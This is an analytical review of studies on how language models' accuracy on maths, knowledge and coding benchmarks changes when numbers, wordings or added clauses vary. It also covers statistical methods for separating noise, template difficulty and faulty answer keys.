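The calculation covers only one template, so it cannot explain the drop in accuracy across all 100. But it shows that variants of the same rule can differ in difficulty, so an evaluator needs to check their difficulty as well as the rule.

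Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the numbers in their variants were somewhat larger than in the originals. They widened the ranges because many combinations of numbers break a template's conditions, for example by giving a fraction of a person. But they doubt that the larger numbers had much effect. They found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma2-9B-it's solutions were correct for the originals and 98.3% for the variants.

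This small difference adds up over a problem. If a solution needs three calculations and errors are independent, all three are right about 96.7% of the time for the originals and 95.0% for the variants. Arithmetic errors would then account for nearly 2 points of Gemma2-9B's 7.9-point drop.

Arithmetic errors explain much less of the fall on the hardest problems. On problems with two added clauses, 97.1% of the model's written calculations were still correct. At that rate, a solution with five calculations would have no arithmetic errors about 86% of the time, but the model solved only 41.8% of these problems. Most of its failures must have another cause, such as choosing the wrong operations.

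### Is arithmetic part of reasoning?

Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps. The solver first turns the text into a series of operations, which requires reasoning, and then carries them out, which they consider mechanical. They suggest giving models a calculator so that the test mainly measures the first step.

Mirzadeh and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that they chose their number ranges to test logical reasoning, not arithmetic. The two groups therefore disagree more about how many of the failures were arithmetic slips than about what reasoning is.

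The two steps can be tested separately. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) describes three tasks for this, in addition to the full problem. Applied to the Harborview question, where a mist covers every 4 miles of a 28-mile city in 33 minutes, they would be:

- **Symbolic abstraction:** replace the numbers with letters and ask for the formula, y/d × t.
- **Numerical abstraction:** keep the numbers but ask only for the expression, 28/4 × 33.
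- **Arithmetic computation:** give the model this expression and ask for the result, 231.

If a model gives the right expression for every variant but gets some results wrong, its spread comes from arithmetic errors. If the form of the expression changes from one variant to the next, the model is not applying the rule consistently.

But the two steps are not always easy to separate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's errors on the Harborview question were arithmetic, but it could have avoided them with an easier method, and choosing a method is arguably part of reasoning.

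### Separating templates, variants and numbers

The researchers behind the 2026 re-evaluation used a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical method that can account for shared templates and number size at the same time. They applied it to each AI model separately, in four steps:

1. Record each answer as right or wrong. Set v to 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant.
2. Give every template t its own value uₜ for how easy it is for the AI model. These values follow a bell curve centred on zero and are the "random effects".
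3. Fit the formula log-odds of a right answer = a + uₜ + b × v. The number a sets the general level of success, and b measures how much harder the variants are than the originals of the same templates.
4. Repeat the fit on up to 2,000 artificial redraws of the data, a procedure called bootstrapping, to see how much b could vary by chance.

The number e^b is an *odds ratio*. For the base version of Gemma2-9B it was 0.43, so the odds of solving a variant were 43% of the odds of solving the original. This ratio lowers a 50% chance of success on a template to 30%, but a 99% chance only to about 98%. Most templates were either very easy or very hard for the model, so its average accuracy fell by just 7.9 points, from 69.0% to 61.1%.

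The drop was statistically significant for eight of the 20 models. But each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so we would expect about one in 20 tests. After the researchers corrected for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. It was by far the largest, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other models may have lost accuracy too. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, with a median loss of about 6 points. The data suggest a modest general drop, but they are too limited to show which models it affected, and all the models shared the same 100 originals.

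The researchers also compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that the variants had larger ones. At the cutoff where the two distributions differed most, the share of numbers below it was 12 percentage points lower for the variants. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

They then added number size to the formula for the eight models with a significant drop, and four of the drops were no longer significant. Larger numbers don't necessarily explain all four. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size probably accounts for a good part of the drop. For Gemma-2B, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, a small change that was enough to make the drop non-significant.

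### Different models failed for different reasons

Changing the format of the solved examples gave clearer evidence about arithmetic. In two of the new formats, the models wrote a Python function instead of a worked solution, and the computer did the calculations. The results for Phi-2 were:

| Format of the examples | Originals | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Usual worked solutions | 60.0% | 39.7% |
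| Reworded solutions | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Solutions that first list the given quantities | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Python functions | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| Python functions that first list the quantities | 66.0% | 63.8% |

Phi-2 lost 20 points when it did its own arithmetic and almost none when a computer did the arithmetic. It must usually have used the right operations, so the drop was mainly a sign of weak arithmetic.

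The researchers suggest other causes for other models. Gemma-2B lost about 10 points with reworded solutions but none when the examples first listed the quantities, so it may have had trouble tracking which number belonged to which object. The base version of Llama-3-8B often gave no answer in the new written formats, and its accuracy on the variants fell from 47.4% to 16.6% and 13.2%. The researchers think following an unfamiliar format interfered with solving the problem.

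The only explanation found for the drop in Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B was that the models repeated patterns from their training data. The evidence given is that the drop was significant only in the usual format and didn't depend on number size. This evidence is weak for Gemma2-9B, because its drop was still 5.5 points with reworded solutions, and the odds ratio was 0.50, close to the original 0.43. The main change was that the result was no longer significant.

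These explanations are only hypotheses because they are based solely on the models' answers. But the Phi-2 results still show that one model's drop can have quite a different cause from another's.

### Newer models lose less

Later models lose less accuracy when names and numbers change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, with at least five runs per question. Llama 4 Maverick lost 3.5 points, OpenAI's o3 lost 2.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9. GPT-5 lost 1.3 points with medium reasoning effort and 1.7 with minimal effort. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) also found that every model it tested lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic and its two harder versions.

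These small losses may have causes other than new numbers. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.8 points on paraphrases, which keep the numbers the same, almost as much as it lost on GSM-Symbolic. Wrong answer keys can also lower accuracy on variants.

The standard deviation across parallel sets now gives little information on these problems. GPT-5 answers about 97% of them correctly, and at that accuracy the standard deviation on a 100-question test cannot exceed 1.7 points if answers are independent.

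Singh and colleagues made harder variants by rewriting the story while keeping the numbers, the calculation and the answer. For example, a problem about a spreading infection became one about a spreading rumour. The models' accuracy fell by about 2.6 to 6.8 points on the GSM8K variants. Larger numbers cannot explain the drop, but the selection of questions might. They first gave the variants to three other models and removed many of those on which all three agreed, so the remaining questions were more likely to cause errors than a random sample of rewritten stories.

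### An irrelevant clause is a different test

The largest drops in accuracy in the 2024 study came from adding information that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

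On such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on them than on the original questions, and they consider this the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning.

The test with irrelevant clauses is easy to confuse with the others. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes the study as varying the number of clauses and reports that a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. That figure comes from the irrelevant clauses, not from the added steps in the phone problem. A new number changes the calculation under the same rule, whereas an irrelevant clause leaves the calculation unchanged but also requires the solver to decide whether the new information matters.

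Sometimes either decision is reasonable. A rerun in 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the evaluators used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones, which gave them 945 usable questions. They then used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed.

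One clause that passed was about unpaid days off in February, when the question was about a later month. In one that failed, some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be two-pointers. A solver who changes the score because of that clause has probably understood the question better than a solver who ignores it, but their answer won't match the answer key.

With all the clauses included, accuracy fell almost as much as in the 2024 study. On the 117 questions that passed the audit, it fell by at most 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The evaluators conclude that the models had mostly made sensible use of information that seemed relevant.

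That explanation fits the basketball question better than the kiwi question, where subtracting the small fruit is wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two small models eight solved examples from other questions, whose correct solutions ignored the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If these models had only misunderstood what the questioner wanted, the examples should have helped.

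Other recent evidence suggests that stronger models now handle irrelevant information fairly well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* added increasing amounts of distracting context to the same 100 original problems. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed.

The rerun cannot show that the 2024 result was wrong, because nobody outside the original team can check how many of its clauses were ambiguous. The audit may also have removed the clauses most likely to mislead a model. GPT-5.5 is a language model too, so if it mistakes an irrelevant clause for a relevant one, the clause fails the audit and the other models are never tested on it. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two auditors often disagreed. The drops were not significant under either audit, but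 human judges would be a more independent check.

A modest effect could also go undetected in the smaller sample. With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is at least 4 points either way.

The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, and that model's drop also disappeared on the audited questions. The improvement therefore came from choosing different clauses, and the rerun doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem.

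## What does variation across variants reveal that average accuracy hides?

A model often answers one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly. When evaluators reword questions or change their numbers, many individual results may switch between right and wrong even though average accuracy moves by only a few points. Average accuracy also doesn't show how many rules a model applies correctly every time.

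The studies below tested models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind today's leading models, so the exact scores are mostly of historical interest. The problem may persist, though, since GPT-5.4 still gave mixed results on new versions of ARC puzzles.

### Similar averages, different questions

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, from the small Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on paraphrases of questions from four collections. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics. They used 152 to 1,129 questions from each.

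Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. But for up to 23% of questions, the majority result across paraphrases differed from the result on the original. Up to 47% of questions had conflicting results across their wordings.

Both maximums come from Qwen-3 0.6B. On MATH-500, it solved 58.9% of the original questions and 54.3% by majority result. The net loss was only 4.6 points because about 9% of the questions went from wrong to right, while about 14% went from right to wrong.

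The results also show how many questions a model solved in every wording, in some wordings or in none:

| Model and questions | Average accuracy | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 37.4% | 25.0% | 24.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 73.7% | 58.5% | 27.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 89.7% | 70.0% | 26.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 58.3% | 22.2% | 64.9% | 12.9% |

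Faghih and colleagues call the "sometimes solved" column the reliability gap. GPT-4.1's gap was around 25 points on all three collections, although the model's average accuracy ranged from 37% to 90%.

The GSM8K rows should be read with some caution because the paper's tables disagree. The 64.9% for Qwen-3 0.6B is well above the 47% reported elsewhere for the same model and questions. GPT-4.1 always solves 70.0% of questions in one table and 87.2% in another. The lower figure fits the other results better. If the higher one were right, only 9.3% of questions would have mixed results, and the less common result could make up at most 4.7% of answers averaged across all questions, which is below the reported 5.3%.

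On the two factual collections, many of the conflicts are between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting results on 47% of SimpleQA questions but solved only 2.4% of them in any wording, so nearly all of its conflicts were of this kind. On TruthfulQA, 23% of its results changed, and only about half of those changes involved a correct answer. A switch between a wrong answer and a refusal matters to users, but it is not evidence that the model knew the answer.

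### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

A result that changes with the wording is a sign of instability only if the question's meaning stayed the same. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the questions in each remaining pair had the same meaning. A second model, trained to detect whether one text implies another, also had to classify each question as implying the other.

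Five people checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

Even at these high rates, a question with many paraphrases can easily include a faulty one. GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of the paraphrases were faulty and the faults were spread at random, almost half of the questions would have at least one. These faults could explain a large part of the 26.5% of questions that GPT-4.1 solved only sometimes.

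Two other results also suggest that much of the instability comes from faulty paraphrases rather than from the models. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, but its majority result was still correct on 93.6% of questions. A few faulty paraphrases per question would lower the average but rarely change the majority result. Also, every model with at least 94% accuracy on the originals had mixed results on 23% to 30% of the questions, whether or not it reasoned at length before answering. If the instability came mainly from the models, we would expect it to vary more between them.

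Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with the human judges to about 97.7%. The share of questions whose majority result differed from the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen-3 0.6B, it rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. The weak model's instability therefore seems real, while faulty paraphrases probably caused a good part of the strong models' apparent instability.

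TruthfulQA gives better evidence about strong models because its paraphrases were more reliable. When Qwen-3 32B reasoned at length on this benchmark, the share of questions it always solved rose from 44.1% to 69.8%, and the share it solved only sometimes fell from 31.4% to 17.8%.

Chance and unequal difficulty could produce all the variation in the counts. If every GSM8K question had been equally hard for GPT-4.1, and its results on different wordings had been independent, it would have solved every wording of fewer than 40% of the questions. It actually did so for 70.0%. Run-to-run noise probably didn't cause most of the mixed results, because decoding was greedy. But Faghih and colleagues didn't repeat identical prompts, so we can't tell how much noise remained.

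### Using several wordings to improve answers

If a model can answer a question in some wordings, seeing several wordings might help it find the answer. To test this, Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Accuracy improved for six of the models.

Most of these gains are less impressive than they look. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it refused much less often. GPT-4.1's result is more encouraging, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no change in wrong answers.

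### How many rules does a model apply every time?

Tests that change the numbers in problems also show a large difference between partial and complete success. Yao and colleagues tested 13 models on variants of competition problems. Their version of the 2024 AIME has 24 templates with up to five variants each, plus six unchanged problems.

The table compares their scores with the strict score we would expect if all the problems were equally hard for the model and its answers were independent.

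| Model | Original problems | Loose score (mean accuracy) | Strict score | Strict score at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 40.8% | 40.6% | 23.8% | 9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7% | 50.9% | 29.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% | 47% |
| o4-mini-high | 91.8% | 89.0% | 78.1% | 62% |

The first two models solved every variant of a problem much less often than they solved a single variant. Their mean accuracy hardly changed when the problems used new numbers, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the new numbers made no difference.

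As with o4-mini-high on the 2025 AIME, all four strict scores are higher than they would be if all problems were equally difficult, so the errors were concentrated in some problems. The strict scores are also below the loose ones, so some problems had both right and wrong answers. Part of this mixture comes from run-to-run noise, since the first two models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. When Yao and colleagues redrew the stored responses of DAPO-Qwen-32B, its loose score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. This implies that noise made up about a quarter of the variance in individual results for DAPO-Qwen-32B. The share was nearly 40% for Light-R1-7B-DS.

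The paper doesn't report how many problems each model never solved. The four strongest models solved every original problem in the easier AMC23 set, and their strict scores were between 93.4% and 98.8%.

In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues ran a larger test with 230 templates and five variants of each. Half of the templates came from the MATH collection, and the other half came from problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website, which the researchers rewrote as mathematical questions. They kept the new numbers about as difficult as the old ones and found no significant increase in calculation errors.

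Some of the 33 models had similar accuracy but different strict scores. On the MATH variants, o1-preview was right 75.8% of the time and GPT-4o 76.7%. But o1-preview solved all five variants in 42.6% of families, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B was slightly less accurate than o1-preview, at 74.4%, yet it solved all five variants in 52.2% of families. If all the families had been equally hard, the three strict scores would have been between 23% and 27%.

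The gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o is 17 of 115 families. Sampling error alone would not often produce a gap that large between two given models, but it is more likely to produce one somewhere among 33 models. The scoring could also contribute, because it required an exact match with the text of the answer key. A model that sometimes formatted a correct number differently would lose credit for many families but lose little average accuracy.

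Hong and colleagues also count the families in which a model solves the original problem but at most one of the five variants. They interpret this as a failure to understand the problem's structure. On MATH, the share was 6.1% for both DeepSeek-R1, which solved 92.5% of the variants, and Gemma-2-27B, which solved 59.1%. The same rate in such different models suggests that some templates had faulty answer keys or required answers in an unusual format. For example, one template rounds the exact answer 5/13 to 0.38.

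On the LeetCode problems, accuracy was lower and complete success was much rarer. GPT-4o solved 50.1% of the variants, but it solved all five variants in only 20.0% of families. If every variant had been equally difficult, it would have solved all five in about 3% of families, so its errors were again concentrated in some families.

Repeated attempts show that weak models can fail a variant by chance. Llama-3.2-3B solved 26.7% of the LeetCode variants in one attempt, 56.5% at least once in ten attempts, and about 90% at least once in 200. Some of its mixed results in the main test, which allowed one attempt per variant, must therefore be noise. Hong and colleagues give no comparable figures for stronger models.

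### What a thousand variants of each problem add

With only five variants, a family's true accuracy remains uncertain. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) made 250 templates from GSM8K problems and generated 2,000 variants of each, half with numbers from 1 to 99 and half with numbers from 1 to 9,999. With 1,000 different variants, the standard error of a family's accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points.

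Llama-3.1-70B, the best of six older models tested with greedy decoding, solved 97.2% of the original problems, 88.8% of the variants with small numbers and 52.1% of those with large numbers. Memorisation may partly explain the drop between the originals and the small-number variants, because the originals came from the GSM8K training set.

To find out why the models failed, Yang and colleagues had another language model rewrite each wrong solution with letters in place of the numbers. If the resulting formula was correct, they classified the mistake as a calculation error. Otherwise, they classified it as a reasoning error. In a manual check of 300 wrong solutions, the rewriting worked for 90% overall but for only 79% of those with reasoning errors.

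For Llama-3.1-70B, calculation errors rose from 1.2% of solutions on the originals to 7.0% with small numbers and 39.9% with large ones. Reasoning errors rose more slowly, from 1.6% to 4.2% and 8.0%. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore came from harder arithmetic.

These averages can hide large differences within a single family of variants. In one family's original problem, a customer washes several loads at a laundromat and then pays for several dryers by the minute. Llama-3.1-70B solved 66.6% of the variants with small numbers, and 286 of its 334 errors were in the arithmetic. It solved none of the variants with large numbers, and the classifier labeled 855 errors as reasoning errors.

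In the example that Yang and colleagues give, the cost is $5,274 "for a washer", and the customer does 8,762 loads. The model counted this cost once, while the answer key multiplies it by the number of loads. But $5,274 sounds more like the price of a washing machine than of a wash. The large number changed how a sensible reader would understand the question, so the variant arguably no longer follows the same rule.

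The study reports only averages over all 250 families, though it could have shown how many each model had mastered. In 158 of the templates, some variants were duplicates because the conditions allowed too few combinations of numbers. Without these templates, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was lower, at 81.9% with small numbers and 35.5% with large ones.

### Programming problems and edge cases

Honarvar and colleagues collected enough results to separate noise from differences between variants. They gave 22 models 100 variants of each of 60 programming templates, asked every question five times, and ran the whole test at two temperatures. This produced 1.32 million answers. To check the questions, two experienced programmers solved one variant of each template. After this check, the researchers reworded ten templates and corrected the automatic tests for ten.

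The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median accuracy above 95% across the 60 templates, but each did far worse on 9 to 14 of them. Their errors were therefore concentrated in particular templates, which an overall average would not show.

Random sampling explains some of the mixed results, but not all. Setting the temperature to zero made some models much more consistent over the five attempts and usually had little effect on accuracy. At that temperature, on the median template, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved at least 98% of the variants in all five attempts. Other models still solved many templates only partly, although the paper gives no overall count of templates that each model always, sometimes or never solved.

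Differences in difficulty probably explain some of the remaining variation. One template asks for the elements of a list between two positions, excluding both ends. For positions 0 and 1, the answer is an empty list because nothing lies between them. Honarvar and colleagues included such edge cases on purpose, because a programmer who understands the general rule should handle them too. Edge cases are a fair test of the code, but failing on one is weaker evidence of inconsistent reasoning than failing on an ordinary pair of positions.

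### Large swings on one simple question

The clearest evidence of variation that chance cannot explain comes from a question about a family. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters, keeping both at seven or below. The correct answer is always one more than Alice's number of sisters.

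The researchers tested four versions, with at least 30 attempts for every combination of model, version and prompt style. GPT-4 averaged 48% across the versions, but it was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. If all four had been equally hard, each success rate, based on 60 attempts, would have had a standard error of about 6.5 points, so chance could not produce such a difference. The same pattern appeared whether the prompt asked GPT-4 to think carefully or to give only the answer.

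GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, and their scores also varied widely between versions. Most other models tested scored below 40%, and many scored close to zero on every version, which left little room for variation.

To rule out simpler causes, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question in three ways:

- The number of brothers that Alice's sister has is already stated, so this question tests whether the model understands the family relationships.
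- The number of siblings that Alice has also requires adding the two numbers.
- The total number of girls is the number of sisters plus one, so this question has the same answer as the original but doesn't ask the model to take the brother's point of view.

Models that had failed the original question did well on all three, and most of the variation disappeared. They could evidently read the numbers, add them and recognise Alice as a girl. That leaves combining these steps as the difficulty, but it doesn't explain why some numbers caused so much more trouble than others. The test also covers few versions of each question, so it cannot show how common such extreme swings in accuracy are across other rules. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge this lack of variety as a key limitation.

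Success on all four versions did not always mean a model could handle similar questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared about a month after the Alice question became public, solved nearly every version and a copy that replaced Alice with Bob. But its accuracy fell sharply on an unpublished question that included both Alice and Bob.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published question had entered the model's training data. To show that this could happen, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the question. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions but remained poor on the question with both names. Training on a template can therefore remove the variation without teaching the model to solve a closely related question. It is unknown whether this happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

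Later reasoning models did better, though many remained unstable. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% across six sets of numbers in a version about male and female friends, and its accuracy still varied widely between them, despite its score of 97.3% on MATH-500. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only a little and averaged more than 70% over this and two harder versions. Their training data are not public, so Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these models had been trained on the questions.

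## When does low variance mean that a model fails consistently?

When accuracy is close to zero, low variance means that the model fails consistently. A model that always succeeds also has a variance of 0, so accuracy is needed to distinguish the two, but it doesn't explain the failure. The model may repeat one mistake or lack the skill altogether, or its answers may be correct but marked wrong because the answer key is faulty.

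### Four combinations of accuracy and spread

The table gives an example of each combination for a model tested on ten families of five variants. Spread here means the variance within each family, averaged over the families.

| Combination | Example | Mean accuracy | Spread | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy, low spread | always solves nine families, never the tenth | 90% | 0 | applies most rules reliably |
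| High accuracy, high spread | solves four of five variants in every family | 80% | 0.16 | usually succeeds, but may slip on any rule |
| Low accuracy, high spread | solves two of five variants in every family | 40% | 0.24 | has a partial method, or guesses |
| Low accuracy, low spread | always solves one family, never the other nine | 10% | 0 | fails consistently |

The first model has high overall accuracy but still fails one rule every time, so evaluators need to check each family of variants for consistent failure.

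Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, sorted single questions in a similar way. They put each multiple-choice question to a model ten times without changing it, and called the model "sure" if at least nine answers were the same. These results are from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge:

| Model and temperature | Sure and right | Unsure | Sure and wrong | Mean accuracy |
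|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 0.3 | 43% | 47% | 10% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, 1.0 | 10% | 90% | 1% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 0.3 | 80% | 2% | 18% | 80.5% |

The larger model is far more accurate, but it is consistently wrong on almost twice as many questions as the smaller one. At a temperature of 1.0, the smaller model is consistently wrong on only 1% of questions because random sampling makes its answers less consistent, including the right ones, so the low figure is not a strength.

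In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. As the models grew, errors that changed from sample to sample became much rarer, while errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A stronger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be consistent.

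Those models date from 2024, but newer coding agents fail the same way. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a code change in every run, and on 19 of the tasks all five changes failed the project's tests. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this happened on only four tasks, partly because it submitted nothing in 30% of its runs, which at least alerts the user to the failure.

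*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined medical mistakes that clinicians had validated, and presented each situation in several forms. Among models with similar benchmark results, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to these mistakes. Within a single model, however, greater consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes on that concept, so a doctor could not use consistency to tell which answers to distrust.

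### Did training teach a model to fail the same way?

Zhou and colleagues studied a case in which training made a model's results more uniform. They took 6,701 variants of 1,121 GSM8K problems and 1,513 variants of 268 MATH problems from *ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Each variant changes the numbers in the original problem.

They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on GSM8K problems with solutions written as Python programs. The computer does the arithmetic in such a solution, so a wrong result usually means that the program itself is wrong. One training set kept the original names and numbers, and another replaced them with variables. The two gave nearly identical results on GSM8K. For Llama-3.1-8B, trained with variables and tested on writing programs for GSM8K problems, the results were:

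| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on variants | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Drop from originals to variants | 14.4 points | 13.7 points |
| New errors (original right, at least one variant wrong) | 431 | 212 |
| Shared errors (original wrong, at least one variant wrong) | 137 | 115 |
| Recovered errors (original wrong, at least one variant right) | 167 | 87 |

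Training halved the number of new errors but hardly changed the drop in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model became more consistent without reducing the drop, and that models "learn to fail the same way". They suggest that a model that fails consistently has learned a wrong method, while one that fails inconsistently has not yet learned a stable one.

The table alone doesn't support that conclusion. Accuracy rose by about five points on both originals and variants, so the drop between them could not shrink much. Shared errors also fell.

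The comparison also mixes two ways of scoring. The 14.4-point drop was calculated from the model's unrounded answers, while the error counts are based on answers after automatic rounding. Rounding raised accuracy on the variants from 76.0% to 83.1%. If it made no difference to the originals, the drop shrank from 7.6 to 5.2 points.

The evidence for uniform failure is in the paper's appendix, which counts the families where the model got every variant wrong. Combining those counts with the figures above gives a rough picture of all 1,121 families:

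| Result on the variants | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 541 | 790 |
| Some right, some wrong | 543 | 260 |
| All wrong | 37 | 71 |

For the last row, we add the families where the model also failed the original (20 before training, 48 after) to those where it solved the original (17 before, 23 after). For the first row, we subtract new errors from the number of originals solved, then add the families where the model failed only the original (35 before, 13 after). The published counts are inconsistent with one another by up to about 15 families, so all of these numbers are approximate.

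Zhou and colleagues are right that consistent failure increased. It nearly doubled but still affected only 6% of families, and the all-right group grew by about seven families for every one added to the all-wrong group. Training mostly made success more uniform. Mistral-7B changed similarly, from about 275 to 442 families all right and from 199 to 234 all wrong.

A count of failed families also can't show whether the model made the same mistake each time. Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 consistent failures by hand and found that in some, the model repeated a single error across all the variants, while in others it made a small set of different errors. They don't report how many failures were of each kind.

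### Wrong answer keys

Some of the 71 families may reflect wrong answer keys rather than failures by the model, because a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong on every variant whose key is wrong. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a program for each original question and kept the program if it produced the known answer. GPT-4o then proposed new numbers and rewrote the question, and the program's output became the new answer key.

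Checking a program on one set of numbers can miss a serious mistake. If the original question is about 2 boxes of 2 pens, a program that adds the numbers instead of multiplying them still gives 4. But it produces the wrong answer key for almost every other variant, which makes the whole family of variants unusable.

Three experts reviewed 100 GSM8K cases and 100 MATH cases for Yu and colleagues, and found errors in 8 of the GSM8K cases and 17 of the MATH cases. The main causes were programs that did not capture the reasoning and new values that made no sense, such as negative amounts. Zhou and colleagues give these figures, 8% and 17%, as the rates of wrong answer keys in their variants.

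If 8% of the 1,121 GSM8K families have a faulty program, that is about 90 families, more than the 71 that the trained model always failed. With only 100 cases checked, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Some faulty programs may go wrong only for certain numbers, but wrong answer keys could still account for many of the 71 families. They could also account for part of the rise from 37 to 71, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will less often match a wrong key by accident.

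Wrong answer keys are less likely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o with worked solutions fell from 93.7% on the GSM8K originals to 75.7% on the variants. With 8% of the keys wrong, a perfect model would still score about 92%.

Programming benchmarks have had the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI also found flaws in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

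Flawed tests like those found in these audits could also explain some of the failures that Mehta found. Every model failed the same eight of the 50 tasks in every run, and Mehta suggests that the obvious reading of those bug reports leads to the wrong fix. If flawed tests were as common among the 50 tasks as in the whole benchmark, about eight tasks would have them. Those may not be the eight that every model failed, but someone should check the tests before attributing the failures to the models.

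### Mistakes that the model really makes

The simplest cause of consistent failure is applying the same wrong procedure to every variant. Suppose a problem asks how many 12-seat vans a class of 50 needs. Dividing gives 4.17, so the class needs five vans. A model that never rounds up will fail this variant and nearly every other one, even though it divides correctly.

Zhou and colleagues found many errors of this type. Automatic rounding raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K variants by 6.9 points before training and 8.5 points after it, even though the training programs included explicit rounding steps. Some of this gain may come from errors in the answer key rather than in the model's answers, because they also list rounding mismatches among the causes of wrong keys.

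A second possibility is that **the task is beyond the model**. Granite-3.1-2B-instruct, a small IBM model, averaged 29.6% on MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions on which guessing would give 20%. Yet Pinhanez and colleagues found that it was consistently wrong on 53% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3. A model without the necessary knowledge can still give one option a slightly higher probability than the others, and at a low temperature it will choose that option nearly every time. On open questions, such a model is more likely to give a different wrong answer to each variant. Its results then have no variance because every answer is wrong, but its output agreement is low.

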